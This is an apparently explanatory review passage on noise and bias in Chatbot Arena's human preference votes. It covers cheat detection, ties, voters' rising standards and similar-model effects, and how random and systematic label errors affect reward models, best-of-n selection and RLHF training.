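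The real number of dishonest accounts could be higher, because the test flags an account only if chance would produce such a large departure less than once in 100,000 cases. If an honest voter goes against the consensus 30% of the time, a cheat who went against it every time would need ten votes to reach the threshold ($0.3^{10}$ is about 6 in a million). Most of Arena's voters never cast ten votes, so a test like this would miss nearly all the cheats among them.

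A looser threshold would catch more cheats but also more honest people. Huang, Nasr and colleagues base their detection method on the assumption that honest voters have similar preferences among models. A visitor who sincerely prefers short, plain answers from an unpopular model would therefore look suspicious, and removing that person's votes would make the data less representative.

### Repeated prompts

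A dataset can also contain many duplicate requests. WebDev Arena offered sample prompts on its main screen, and many visitors used them. When Arena removed the duplicates, the number of votes fell by 40%, from 103,096 to 61,473, but the ranking changed by only a few minor swaps.

Repetition is less common in the text battles. Arena's official analysis keeps only a sample of the votes on the most repeated 0.1% of prompts, to reduce their weight. This cuts the text-free log by about 7%, to 1,670,250 votes, according to *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), a study of how many false votes a ranking can withstand.

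When prompts are repeated, much of a reward model's training covers the same few requests, though repetition doesn't itself make a label wrong. People who use these prompts may also vote differently than they would on their own questions. In Chen and colleagues' sample, visitors voted "both bad" in 11.1% of battles with frequently repeated prompts and 17.7% of the others. The repeated prompts may be easier, or people may be less demanding when they don't need the answer.

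### What a tie means

Ranking software usually treats a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, and moves their scores closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Arena votes from 106,000 text battles, 24,000 battles between models that search the web, and 30,000 between models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. That is too many to be ordinary ties alone, so the researchers probably also counted votes that both answers were bad.

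They went through each dataset in chronological order. Before each battle, they used the models' current scores to predict a win, loss or draw, and afterwards they updated the scores. They then repeated the process without updating the scores after draws, though they still predicted draws. If draws contained useful information about the models, skipping those updates should have made the predictions worse.

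Ignoring draws improved the predictions slightly. With Bradley–Terry scores, accuracy in the web-search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Across the three datasets, the average relative increase in accuracy was 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on which of four rating methods the researchers used. Ignoring the same number of votes at random didn't help, so the improvement came from ignoring draws in particular.

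Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend more on the question than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Compared with other prompts, those with a difficulty of 0 were 1.37 times as likely to end in a draw, and the most objective prompts were 1.35 times as likely. Highly subjective prompts were less likely to end in a draw. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps.

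Counting both-bad votes as draws may hide part of the pattern, because a draw can then mean either that both models succeeded at an easy task or that both failed at a hard one. The relation between easy prompts and ordinary ties could therefore be stronger than 1.37.

Ties are also more common when the two answers are similar. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models. This difference mostly remained when they compared pairs with similar gaps in score. Pairs of models that used more similar wording also tied more often. When two models have equal ratings because they are good at different things, voters may still have a clear favourite in any particular battle, but they have little to choose between when the answers are nearly the same.

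When developers drop ties to make preference pairs, they lose a larger share of the easy and objective questions, where both models were probably right, than of the subjective ones. The training data may therefore depend more on taste than the original requests did.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

Voters' standards can change too. Arena's models improved greatly between May 2023 and August 2024. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from the last month would have scored 78% against an average model from the first. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6% of battles) as at the start (19.4%).

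To find out whether voters had become harder to please, Chen and colleagues looked only at models that hadn't changed. They kept dated versions that developers promise not to alter, such as `gpt-4-0613`, and open-weight models, which anyone can download as a fixed copy. They excluded names like `gemini-pro`, which can refer to a newer model from one month to the next. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models.

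They then estimated how the share of both-bad votes changed over time within each pair:

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023}$$

Each pair has its own starting level, $\alpha$, so a pair of weak models can have a high share of both-bad votes throughout without affecting the result. The coefficient $\beta$ measures only the change over time for the same two models. It was 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average share of 17.1%.

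Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation on many subsets of the votes:

| Votes compared | Rise in both-bad votes (percentage points a month) |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Easy English prompts with one exchange | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
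| Each voter's first recorded vote | 1.25 |

Both-bad votes rose even on easy prompts, which makes it less likely that visitors were only asking harder questions. They also rose for models with stable answer lengths, which counts against the idea that developers had quietly changed how they ran the models. Changes to Arena's voting page don't seem to explain the rise either, since both-bad votes also rose between those changes.

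The same voters became harsher, so the rise didn't come only from more critical people joining the site. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote. One identifier may sometimes cover several people who share a network address. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise through longer experience with better chatbots.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its exact rate. 92% of these votes were cast in 2024, and half are on pairs judged over about two months or less, so the long trend comes from joining many short ones. For the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Chen and colleagues also identified 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of both-bad votes rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3%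 overall.

The result is also uncertain because the prompts and answers changed over time, even though the models didn't. Controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty tags barely changed the result, but the log doesn't include the text of the prompts or answers. The researchers also can't tell whether voters raised their standards or got better at spotting flaws.

### Which judgements changed

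Voters became much more likely to reject both answers. The additional both-bad votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed about the same. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month in 2024, with a margin of error that allows for a total change of about two points either way over the period.

The results for 2023 are less clear. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point by 9.4 points, then partly recovered. Arena had far fewer votes and models then, so it is hard to tell whether voters' relative judgements changed.

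This is mostly good for developers who use only preference pairs, since the votes they keep seem to have had a fairly stable meaning in 2024. Rising standards still affect which comparisons they keep, since one that had a winner in January might get a both-bad vote by August.

Rising standards are a bigger problem when training a reward model to judge whether an answer is good enough. Both-bad votes are the obvious training data for this, but visitors in 2024 were more likely to reject an answer that visitors in 2023 had accepted. Combining votes from both years would train the model on two different standards under the same label.

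### Fixed reference pairs

Chen and colleagues propose correcting for this by measuring the change on some unchanged pairs and subtracting it from the results for other models. The correction works if voters are becoming harsher towards all models at about the same rate. For example, if a model's both-bad share rises from 15% to 25% over six months while the share for the unchanged pairs rises by eight points, only the remaining two points need an explanation specific to that model.

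They tested this on the 18 unchanged models with the most data. For each one, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include the model, and subtracted it from the results for pairs that did. This correction reduced the average rise in both-bad votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

This only works if an arena keeps showing old models, but Arena's current policy lets it retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. That is sensible for visitors, who want good answers, but it removes potential reference pairs. Chen and colleagues also suggest showing new voters the same saved prompts and answers at intervals, so that changes in the questions couldn't explain changes in the votes. An arena could also ask every visitor both which answer is better and whether it is acceptable,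 instead of making "both bad" an alternative to choosing a winner.

Whether to correct for changing standards depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know if a model has deteriorated needs a constant standard. A developer who wants to satisfy today's users might prefer the most recent votes uncorrected, because users in 2024 aren't wrong to expect more than users did in 2023.

### Sharper verdicts between similar models

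Differences in taste should matter less when two answers are similar in style. A choice between a terse answer and a chatty one depends heavily on which style the voter likes. If both answers are chatty, a small difference in quality may decide the vote.

Bakshi and colleagues found a pattern like this in Arena's votes. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the same gap in scores always gives the same odds of winning. They added a multiplier, $k$, for pairs of related models:

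$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k \, (s_A - s_B)$$

For unrelated models, $k$ is 1. A higher $k$ means votes favour the stronger model more often than the scores predict. In the text-free log, with ties removed, $k$ was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, based on their results against the same other models, Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of its decisive battles with the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7% of 7,797.

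These multipliers apply only to votes with a winner. Similar models also tie more often, and including ties lowers the multiplier for versions of the same model. It falls from 1.37 to 1.21 if ties are a separate outcome, and to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win for both models.

The 140k release, which has newer models but far fewer votes, gives multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they are significantly different from 1, though the evidence for each one is weaker. In that release, similar wording predicted sharper verdicts so well that knowing whether two models were related added little, although knowing this still helped in the 100k release.

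Differences in taste could make votes between unrelated models less predictable than votes between related ones. If related models share a style that voters disagree about, that disagreement has little effect on votes between them. But similar answers might also be easier for each voter to compare on quality, and Bakshi and colleagues can't separate these explanations with Arena's data. Either way, if votes between unrelated models are less predictable for the same gap in scores, a single rate of random noise can't describe the whole dataset.

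The same problem may affect reward models. Developers often make preference pairs from two answers by the same model, which are likely to be more alike than answers from different models. A reward model that uses one scale for both kinds of pair could misjudge the differences in quality. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because a reward model scores individual answers while Arena's formula scores whole models. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, they found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but no clear effect in the training portion alone.

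### Mistakes and real differences

A random click is an error when it selects the worse answer, but Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes shouldn't count as noise. If people are evenly divided between two answers, the split is a fact about the answers, and a reward model that scores them equally has learned it correctly.

Researchers could estimate how much disagreement comes from each source by asking people to judge the same two answers again a few weeks later, without reminding them of their first choice. Someone who clicks at random will often pick the other answer the second time, while someone with a firm preference will usually pick the same one.

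Suppose that people repeat their own choice 90% of the time but agree with another person only 75% of the time. If each person has a settled preference but presses the wrong button with probability $e$, the first figure gives $(1-2e)^2 = 0.8$, so $e$ is about 5%. Let $p$ be the chance that two people's settled preferences match. Then

$$2 \times 0.75 - 1 = (1-2e)^2 \, (2p - 1)$$

and $p$ is about 81%. In this example, slips affect one vote in 20, but two people really prefer different answers in 19% of battles. Cleaning the data could remove the slips, but it couldn't make those people agree.

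The public Arena data don't allow this calculation, because hardly anyone judges the same two answers twice.

Repeated judgements would also make some mistakes look like preferences. Someone who believes a false statement today will probably believe it next month and make the same choice again. Researchers could identify these cases by showing voters a reliable correction after their second vote and letting them vote again. A voter who switches had probably overlooked the false statement or believed it. One who accepts the correction but still prefers the original answer may care more about something else in it.

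## What does random label noise do to a reward model?

Random label noise, such as an accidental click on the wrong button, should average out over many votes, and a short calculation shows how many.

### What flipping does to the labels

Suppose that a share $p$ of careful readers prefer answer A to answer B, and that each label then has a chance $\eta$ of flipping. A label for A can arise in two ways. Either the reader prefers A and the label doesn't flip, or the reader prefers B and it does. The share of labels for A is therefore

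$$p' = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)p$$

If 80% of readers prefer A and 20% of labels flip at random, A gets 68% of the labels. A reward model that fits the clean labels perfectly learns a score gap of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, while one that fits the noisy labels perfectly learns a gap of $\log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$.

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows what survives:

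$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If fewer than half the labels flip, $1-2\eta$ is positive, so the answer that most readers prefer still gets most of the labels, but by a smaller margin.

Random label noise shrinks large score gaps the most. When 20% of labels are flipped, the gap between two nearly equal answers keeps about 60% of its size. If 99% of readers prefer one answer, the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35, or 29% of its original size. No gap can exceed 1.39, because even an answer that everybody prefers gets only 80% of the labels. The reward model can still score the better answer higher when it is a clear win, but the gap is almost the same as for an overwhelming win.

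Noise also raises the number of labels needed to find the better of two close answers. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the better answer's lead over 50%. Randomly flipping a fraction $\eta$ of the labels multiplies the lead by $1-2\eta$, so the number of labels needed rises by a factor of about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. If 55% of readers prefer A, it takes about 270 clean labels to have a 95% chance that the majority favours A. If 20% of labels are flipped, A's expected share falls to 53%, and the same chance takes about 750 labels, 2.8 times as many.

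| Labels flipped | A's share of labels, if 80% prefer A | Score gap | Labels needed for close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 × |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 × |
| 13% | 72% | 0.95 | 1.8 × |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 × |
| 22% | 67% | 0.70 | 3.2 × |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 × |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 × |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 100 × |

The 13% and 22% rows use error rates estimated from LMSYS's expert check. If all those errors were random, the 155,577 pairs that Driss and colleagues drew from Arena would give a reward model about as much information on close comparisons as 85,000 clean pairs (at 13%) or 49,000 (at 22%).

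Errors in the scores do less harm when most prompts have a clear best answer, because a small error then rarely changes which answer scores highest. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, setting an upper limit on how much true quality a chatbot loses by always choosing the answer with the highest estimated score. Reducing the squared error of the scores to an eighth only halves this limit if readers' preferences can be arbitrarily close, but cuts it to about an eighth as preferences approach the clearest case.

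### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes purely random noise. Pan and colleagues argue that the noise in real preference data is not purely random, because people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

Suppose that labels flip 5% of the time on the easiest four fifths of prompts and 40% of the time on the hardest fifth. The hard prompts then need 25 times as many labels as they would without noise, although a calculation from the overall flip rate of 12% would give only 1.7 times as many. If 80% of readers prefer the better answer on every prompt, the reward model learns a score gap of 1.21 on the easy prompts and 0.24 on the hard ones, so its scores give little weight to the choice on a hard prompt even though readers' preference is just as strong there.

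If the error rate on the hard prompts is 60%, perhaps because the worse answers look more convincing there, the better answer gets only 44% of the labels. The model then learns the wrong order, and more votes reinforce the mistake. The overall error rate in this example is 16%, well within the range estimated for Arena's voters, so an average error rate can't establish that the labels still rank the answers correctly.

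Flipping also makes the labels inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that A's true score is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's, so that A's is 4 above C's. After 20% of the labels are flipped, they imply gaps of 0.99 between A and B, 0.99 between B and C, and 1.32 between A and C. The first two gaps add up to 1.98, not 1.32, so no three scores can match all the labels, and training can only find the scores that fit best overall. These scores keep the correct order if all three pairs have equally many labels, but may not if some pairs have more labels than others.

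Finally, the calculation assumes plenty of labels. A reward model usually sees one label for each pair, so it has to learn from similar pairs, and some kinds of answer have few similar pairs in the data.

### Accuracy falls slowly

Experiments mostly confirm that a reward model can still rank answers correctly after many of its training labels are flipped. The only one here that uses real votes from Arena is by Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They added artificial noise to the 55k release (without its ties), HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. They trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

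The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

| Starting model | Arena | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 94.9% | 95.0% | 92.6% | 88.6% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.6% | 93.3% | 84.9% | 78.9% |
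| Llama 2 7B Chat | 92.4% | 93.6% | 90.7% | 92.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that flipping labels has little effect until 30% to 40% of them are flipped. In Arena, the total share of wrong labels would be higher than the share flipped, because some votes were already wrong. If 13% to 22% were wrong to begin with, flipping 30% of all votes at random would leave 35% to 39% wrong.

The percentages make the losses look small, however, because a model that guesses at random is right half the time. If the best accuracy were 65%, guessing would keep 77% of it, and a model that kept 95% of it would have lost more than a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

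Mistakes in the test labels also hide part of the loss in accuracy. If 22% of the test votes are wrong at random, a true drop of 10 points is measured as only 5.6 points, for the same reason that flipping votes shrinks a lead.

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' accuracy held up but their confidence fell. The predicted probability that the preferred answer would win moved towards 0.5 in every dataset, and fastest for models trained on Arena and HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF had more noise from the start, and the same could be true of Arena. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score, so a shrinking gap between the scores doesn't affect it unless the order changes.

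Label noise can help by making an overconfident reward model less confident. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. But a model that gives every answer a 50% chance has no gap, and it is useless for choosing between answers.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped some of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Swapping about 16% halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. The larger model's gap halved when about 33% were swapped.

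If the scores matched the labels' probabilities exactly, every gap would halve by the time 25% of labels had flipped, and large gaps would halve sooner. The smaller model fits this pattern, but the larger model's gaps persisted longer than the formula allows. Wu suggests that larger models resist noise better. The larger model may also have fitted the probabilities loosely, because both models were trained on each pair only once.

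In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a newer and larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better), after replacing some of the ratings with random ones. They then tested the model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

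| Ratings replaced at random | Direction of preference reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The second column is a calculation. Of the seven possible ratings, three agree with a given preference, three oppose it and one is a tie. Replacing half the ratings with random ones therefore reverses about 21% of all ratings and turns another 7% into ties. This weakens the labels about as much as flipping a quarter of them.

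Misjudging the strength of a preference did almost no harm. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every rating one step up or down, RewardBench accuracy was 0.846, slightly higher than with clean labels. A one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

Random ratings reduced accuracy more where the answers were hard to tell apart. With 75% of ratings random, accuracy fell from 0.941 to 0.872 on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and from 0.728 to 0.548 on its difficult ones. RM-Bench doesn't show the same pattern, because the model was already worse than chance on the hard pairs there. Small differences in these results may be luck, since accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 0.619 to 0.724 when the share of random ratings increased from 50% to 75%.

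More data may compensate for a good deal of label noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons by drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry model, so that the worse answer sometimes won. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. The results still followed the trend predicted by the study's theory, though with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons to average out the noise and make the trend as clear.

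### The chatbot can still get worse

Developers use reward models to improve a chatbot's answers. The simplest method is best-of-$n$, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the software returns the one the reward model scores highest. A larger $n$ puts more pressure on the reward model, because it has to pick the best of more answers. If the score keeps rising while true quality falls, the developer has over-optimised.

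An early experiment found that randomly flipping labels can cause over-optimisation. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with 13 simulated ones, built from OpenAI models with different instructions. They trained reward models on the simulated labels with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of them flipped, then used best-of-$n$ to choose among answers from a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. With 25% flipped, the answers' win rate rose and then fell as $n$ increased. This was the lowest flip rate tested that produced over-optimisation, and the effect generally grew with the rate.

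Dubois and colleagues added the noise to make their simulation behave like real annotation. When they trained on labels from crowdworkers, the chatbot's win rate also rose and then fell. When they trained on labels from GPT-4 with a single set of instructions, the win rate kept rising even at $n = 1{,}024$. Using 13 different annotators without random flips didn't produce the fall either, so the flips caused most of the fall.

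They also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself until it writes higher-scoring answers. The table shows how often people preferred the resulting chatbot's answers to those of an older OpenAI model:

| Labels used for training | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| None (the starting chatbot) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 43% |
| GPT-4 with one set of instructions | 50% |
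| Crowdworkers | 55% |

The chatbot trained on the noisy simulated labels was no better than the one it started from. But the 13 simulated annotators differed from the single GPT-4 judge in their preferences as well as their noise. The crowdworkers' labels gave the best result, even though a crowdworker disagreed with the majority of other crowdworkers about 35% of the time. Noisy labels from the people a chatbot is meant to please can evidently be more useful than consistent labels from someone else.

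Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested noise rates from 5% to 50%. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained a version of T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and continue helpful conversations. They generated the correct labels with a much larger reward model, then corrupted them to add noise. They also used this reward model to measure how often the trained chatbot's answers beat the original's.

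Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the chatbot slightly at 45% noise, but training on completely random labels made it worse.

The decline could speed up like this because noise increases the number of labels needed. For close pairs, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped contains as much information as a clean one 16% of its size. That figure falls to 4% at 40% flips and to 1% at 45%. A dataset with many more labels than the model needs can lose most of its information without much effect, but eventually too little remains.

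Gao and colleagues also compared uniform label flips with noise that mostly affected pairs of similar quality, and found that the two did about equal harm at the same overall noise rate. Wu, by contrast, nearly destroyed the reward model's signal by swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact.

One reason may be that Wu swapped every label in the chosen group, so the model learned the wrong order there, whereas with Gao and colleagues' noise the labels still favoured the better answer in a close pair at least half the time. That doesn't explain why swapping the clearest pairs did so little harm. Wu also doesn't say whose scores defined the gaps, which makes the comparison less certain.

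AlpacaFarm and the study by Gao and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, because their chatbots were small and far weaker than current ones, but newer evidence is consistent with their results. Wu had a 2026 reward model trained with some labels swapped choose among 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Outside preference data, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses when 20% to 30% of the reference answers used in training were wrong.

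None of these tests of chatbot quality used Arena's votes. Those that varied the flip rate relied on language models or reward models as judges, so they don't measure how much worse people would find the resulting chatbots. Researchers could measure this by flipping different shares of Arena's labels, training a chatbot on each version, and having people compare the chatbots.

### Why accuracy is a weak test

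A reward model can do well on an accuracy test and still train a chatbot badly, because the test and the training use different answers. The test uses ordinary pairs of answers, many with a clear winner. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, however unusual they are.

Suppose that one answer in 200 is bad but has a fault that makes the reward model give it the highest score. Only about 1% of random test pairs contain such an answer, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But best-of-4 sampling returns such an answer for 2% of prompts, best-of-64 for 27%, and best-of-1,024 for 99%.

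Random flips could create faults like this where training data are scarce. For example, a rare kind of bad answer might appear in only five training pairs and should lose all of them. If 10% of labels flip, it has a 0.9% chance of winning at least three. If 25% flip, the chance is 10%. The reward model may then learn to score that kind of answer highly, and a dataset with hundreds of rare kinds would probably contain several that win most of their pairs this way. For common kinds of answer with thousands of labels, the flips would average out.

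None of the experiments traced over-optimisation to particular rare answers, but the explanation fits what Dubois and colleagues observed. If scoring errors were similar for all answers, increasing $n$ would improve quality less than it should, but wouldn't normally reduce it. For quality to fall, the largest errors have to favour poor answers.

Shrunken score gaps have a separate effect. They don't matter for best-of-$n$, which only uses the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, however, developers usually subtract a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour:

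$$\text{score} - \beta \log \frac{\text{probability of the answer now}}{\text{probability of the answer before training}}$$

Suppose that two answers were equally likely before training and that $\beta$ is 1. With a score gap of 1.39, the ideal trained chatbot writes the better answer four times as often as the worse one. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces the gap to 0.75 and the ratio to 2.1, so training favours the better answer less strongly. A developer who notices this can restore the original ratio by lowering $\beta$ to 0.54, but that also increases the influence of every error in the scores by more than 80%.

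### Noise that nobody notices

Developers could easily miss a moderate amount of noise, since they usually judge reward models by accuracy. Wu could detect even 10% swapped labels by comparing several models trained on the swapped labels with models trained on the originals, but a developer who has only the noisy data can't make that comparison. Best-of-$n$ scores don't reveal the noise either. They rose with $n$ for all of Wu's models, including the one trained on 50% swapped labels, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight.

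Wu also points to a bug that corrupted some of UltraFeedback's ratings and went unnoticed for months, until someone found it by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

Asking people to review their choices may not help. Wu had 50 paid participants choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, he secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They objected in only 9% of cases. One participant, asked about an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained errors. The participants saw only one answer while explaining, and might have noticed more of the swaps if they had seen both.

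Random noise can also strengthen a reward model's existing biases, such as a preference for longer answers. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, even though the swaps favoured neither long nor short answers. This is probably because the model needs many consistent examples to learn what makes an answer accurate or helpful, but only a few to learn that longer answers tend to win, so noise interferes less with learning the preference for length.

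## What happens when the errors all lean the same way?

Unlike a moderate amount of random noise, systematic errors can put the worse answer ahead however many people vote.

Suppose that a visitor compares a short, correct answer with a wrong one that has tidy headings and a confident tone. Correctness adds only 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, because many voters don't notice the error, while the better presentation adds 0.8. The chance that the wrong answer wins is

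$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.8 - 0.5)}} = 0.574$$

A single vote goes to the wrong answer 57% of the time. The majority favours the wrong answer 69% of the time with 11 votes and 93% of the time with 101. With 1,001 votes, the correct answer has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning. A reward model trained on unlimited votes reproduces the voters' preferences exactly, so it scores the wrong answer 0.3 higher than the correct one.

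Testing the reward model on new votes wouldn't reveal the problem. It would score 57% on this pair, the highest accuracy possible, while a reward model that favoured the correct answer would score 43%.

A presentation advantage of 0.8 is large, more than three times style control's coefficient for one standard deviation of extra length. If presentation added only 0.25, the correct answer would still win 56% of the votes. If voters saw a quality difference of 2, the correct answer would win 77% even against the full 0.8. A bias of fixed size therefore reverses the order only when voters see little difference in quality, either because the answers are nearly equal or because the error is hard to spot.

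### How training amplifies a small bias

A chatbot trained on these scores can favour the wrong answer much more strongly than the voters did. If the two answers were equally likely before reinforcement learning, a penalty strength $\beta$ of 1 leads the chatbot to write the wrong answer 57% of the time, as often as voters chose it. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the odds of the wrong answer to $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or 20 to 1, so the chatbot writes it 95% of the time.

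Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar effect, even if the reward model scores the well-presented wrong answer only slightly higher than the short, correct one. If a chatbot writes the wrong answer one time in ten and the correct one otherwise, best-of-16 returns the wrong one for 81% of prompts.

Both calculations assume that the chatbot's answer can be correct or well presented, but not both. If the chatbot can also write a correct answer with tidy headings, that answer scores 0.5 above the well-presented wrong one, and training favours it. The bias then adds some unnecessary headings but does little other harm. The danger is greatest when the chatbot rarely finds the correct answer, or when the rewarded style conflicts with accuracy. For example, a confident tone is misleading when the answer is a guess.

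Length can conflict with accuracy too, at least in programming. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, that the same chatbot had written to the same prompt. One baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, prefers the longer answer, judging by its name. It chose the correct answer in 50% of mathematics pairs and 48% of general-knowledge pairs, no better than guessing, but in only 31% of programming pairs. A reward model that had learned from votes to favour longer answers would usually push a chatbot towards the incorrect program in such a pair.

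### A few hundred biased pairs

*From Lists to Emojis* tests how little biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer formatted answers. The researchers started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and removed the pairs that contained the format they were studying. They then added a small number of artificial pairs, each made up of an answer with bold text or a list and the same answer without that formatting. The label always favoured the formatted version.

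The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested each one on 200 new pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model would choose the formatted answer half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Bold answer preferred | List answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
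| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, they correspond to about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 biased pairs. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because removing formatted answers shrank the dataset. A later experiment in *From Lists to Emojis* deleted every pair with bold text or lists, which removed 57% of the data. If the same share was removed here, 500 pairs would still be only about 1.6% of the remaining pairs.

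The artificial pairs are unusually effective because their answers differ only in formatting, so a reward model can fit the label only by using formatting. The rest of the data doesn't offset this, because it contains no pairs in which the formatted answer loses. Arena's votes are less clear, since a winning answer with a list usually differs from its opponent in many other ways.

In 49,865 decisive votes from Arena's 55k release, 38.8% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of losing ones. Pairs in which only the winner had a list must outnumber pairs in which only the loser had one by about 3,600. For bold text, the difference is about 1,500. Some of those winners had better content, but a reward model can learn this only if it can recognise what made that content better.

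The researchers then used their reward models to train chatbots. For each prompt, the starting chatbot wrote five answers, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used the best and worst as a preference pair for direct preference optimisation. The standard chat version of Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training made it use more, even with the reward model that had received no biased pairs.

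Training in several rounds increased formatting more than training in one. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B that used less formatting, and trained it either on 60,000 prompts at once or in three rounds of 20,000. In the three-round version, the chatbot wrote new answers after each round, so the reward model could reward the extra formatting the chatbot had just learned. After the first round, this chatbot used about as much formatting as the one trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, and the later rounds increased it further. Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced more formatting than the single large round.

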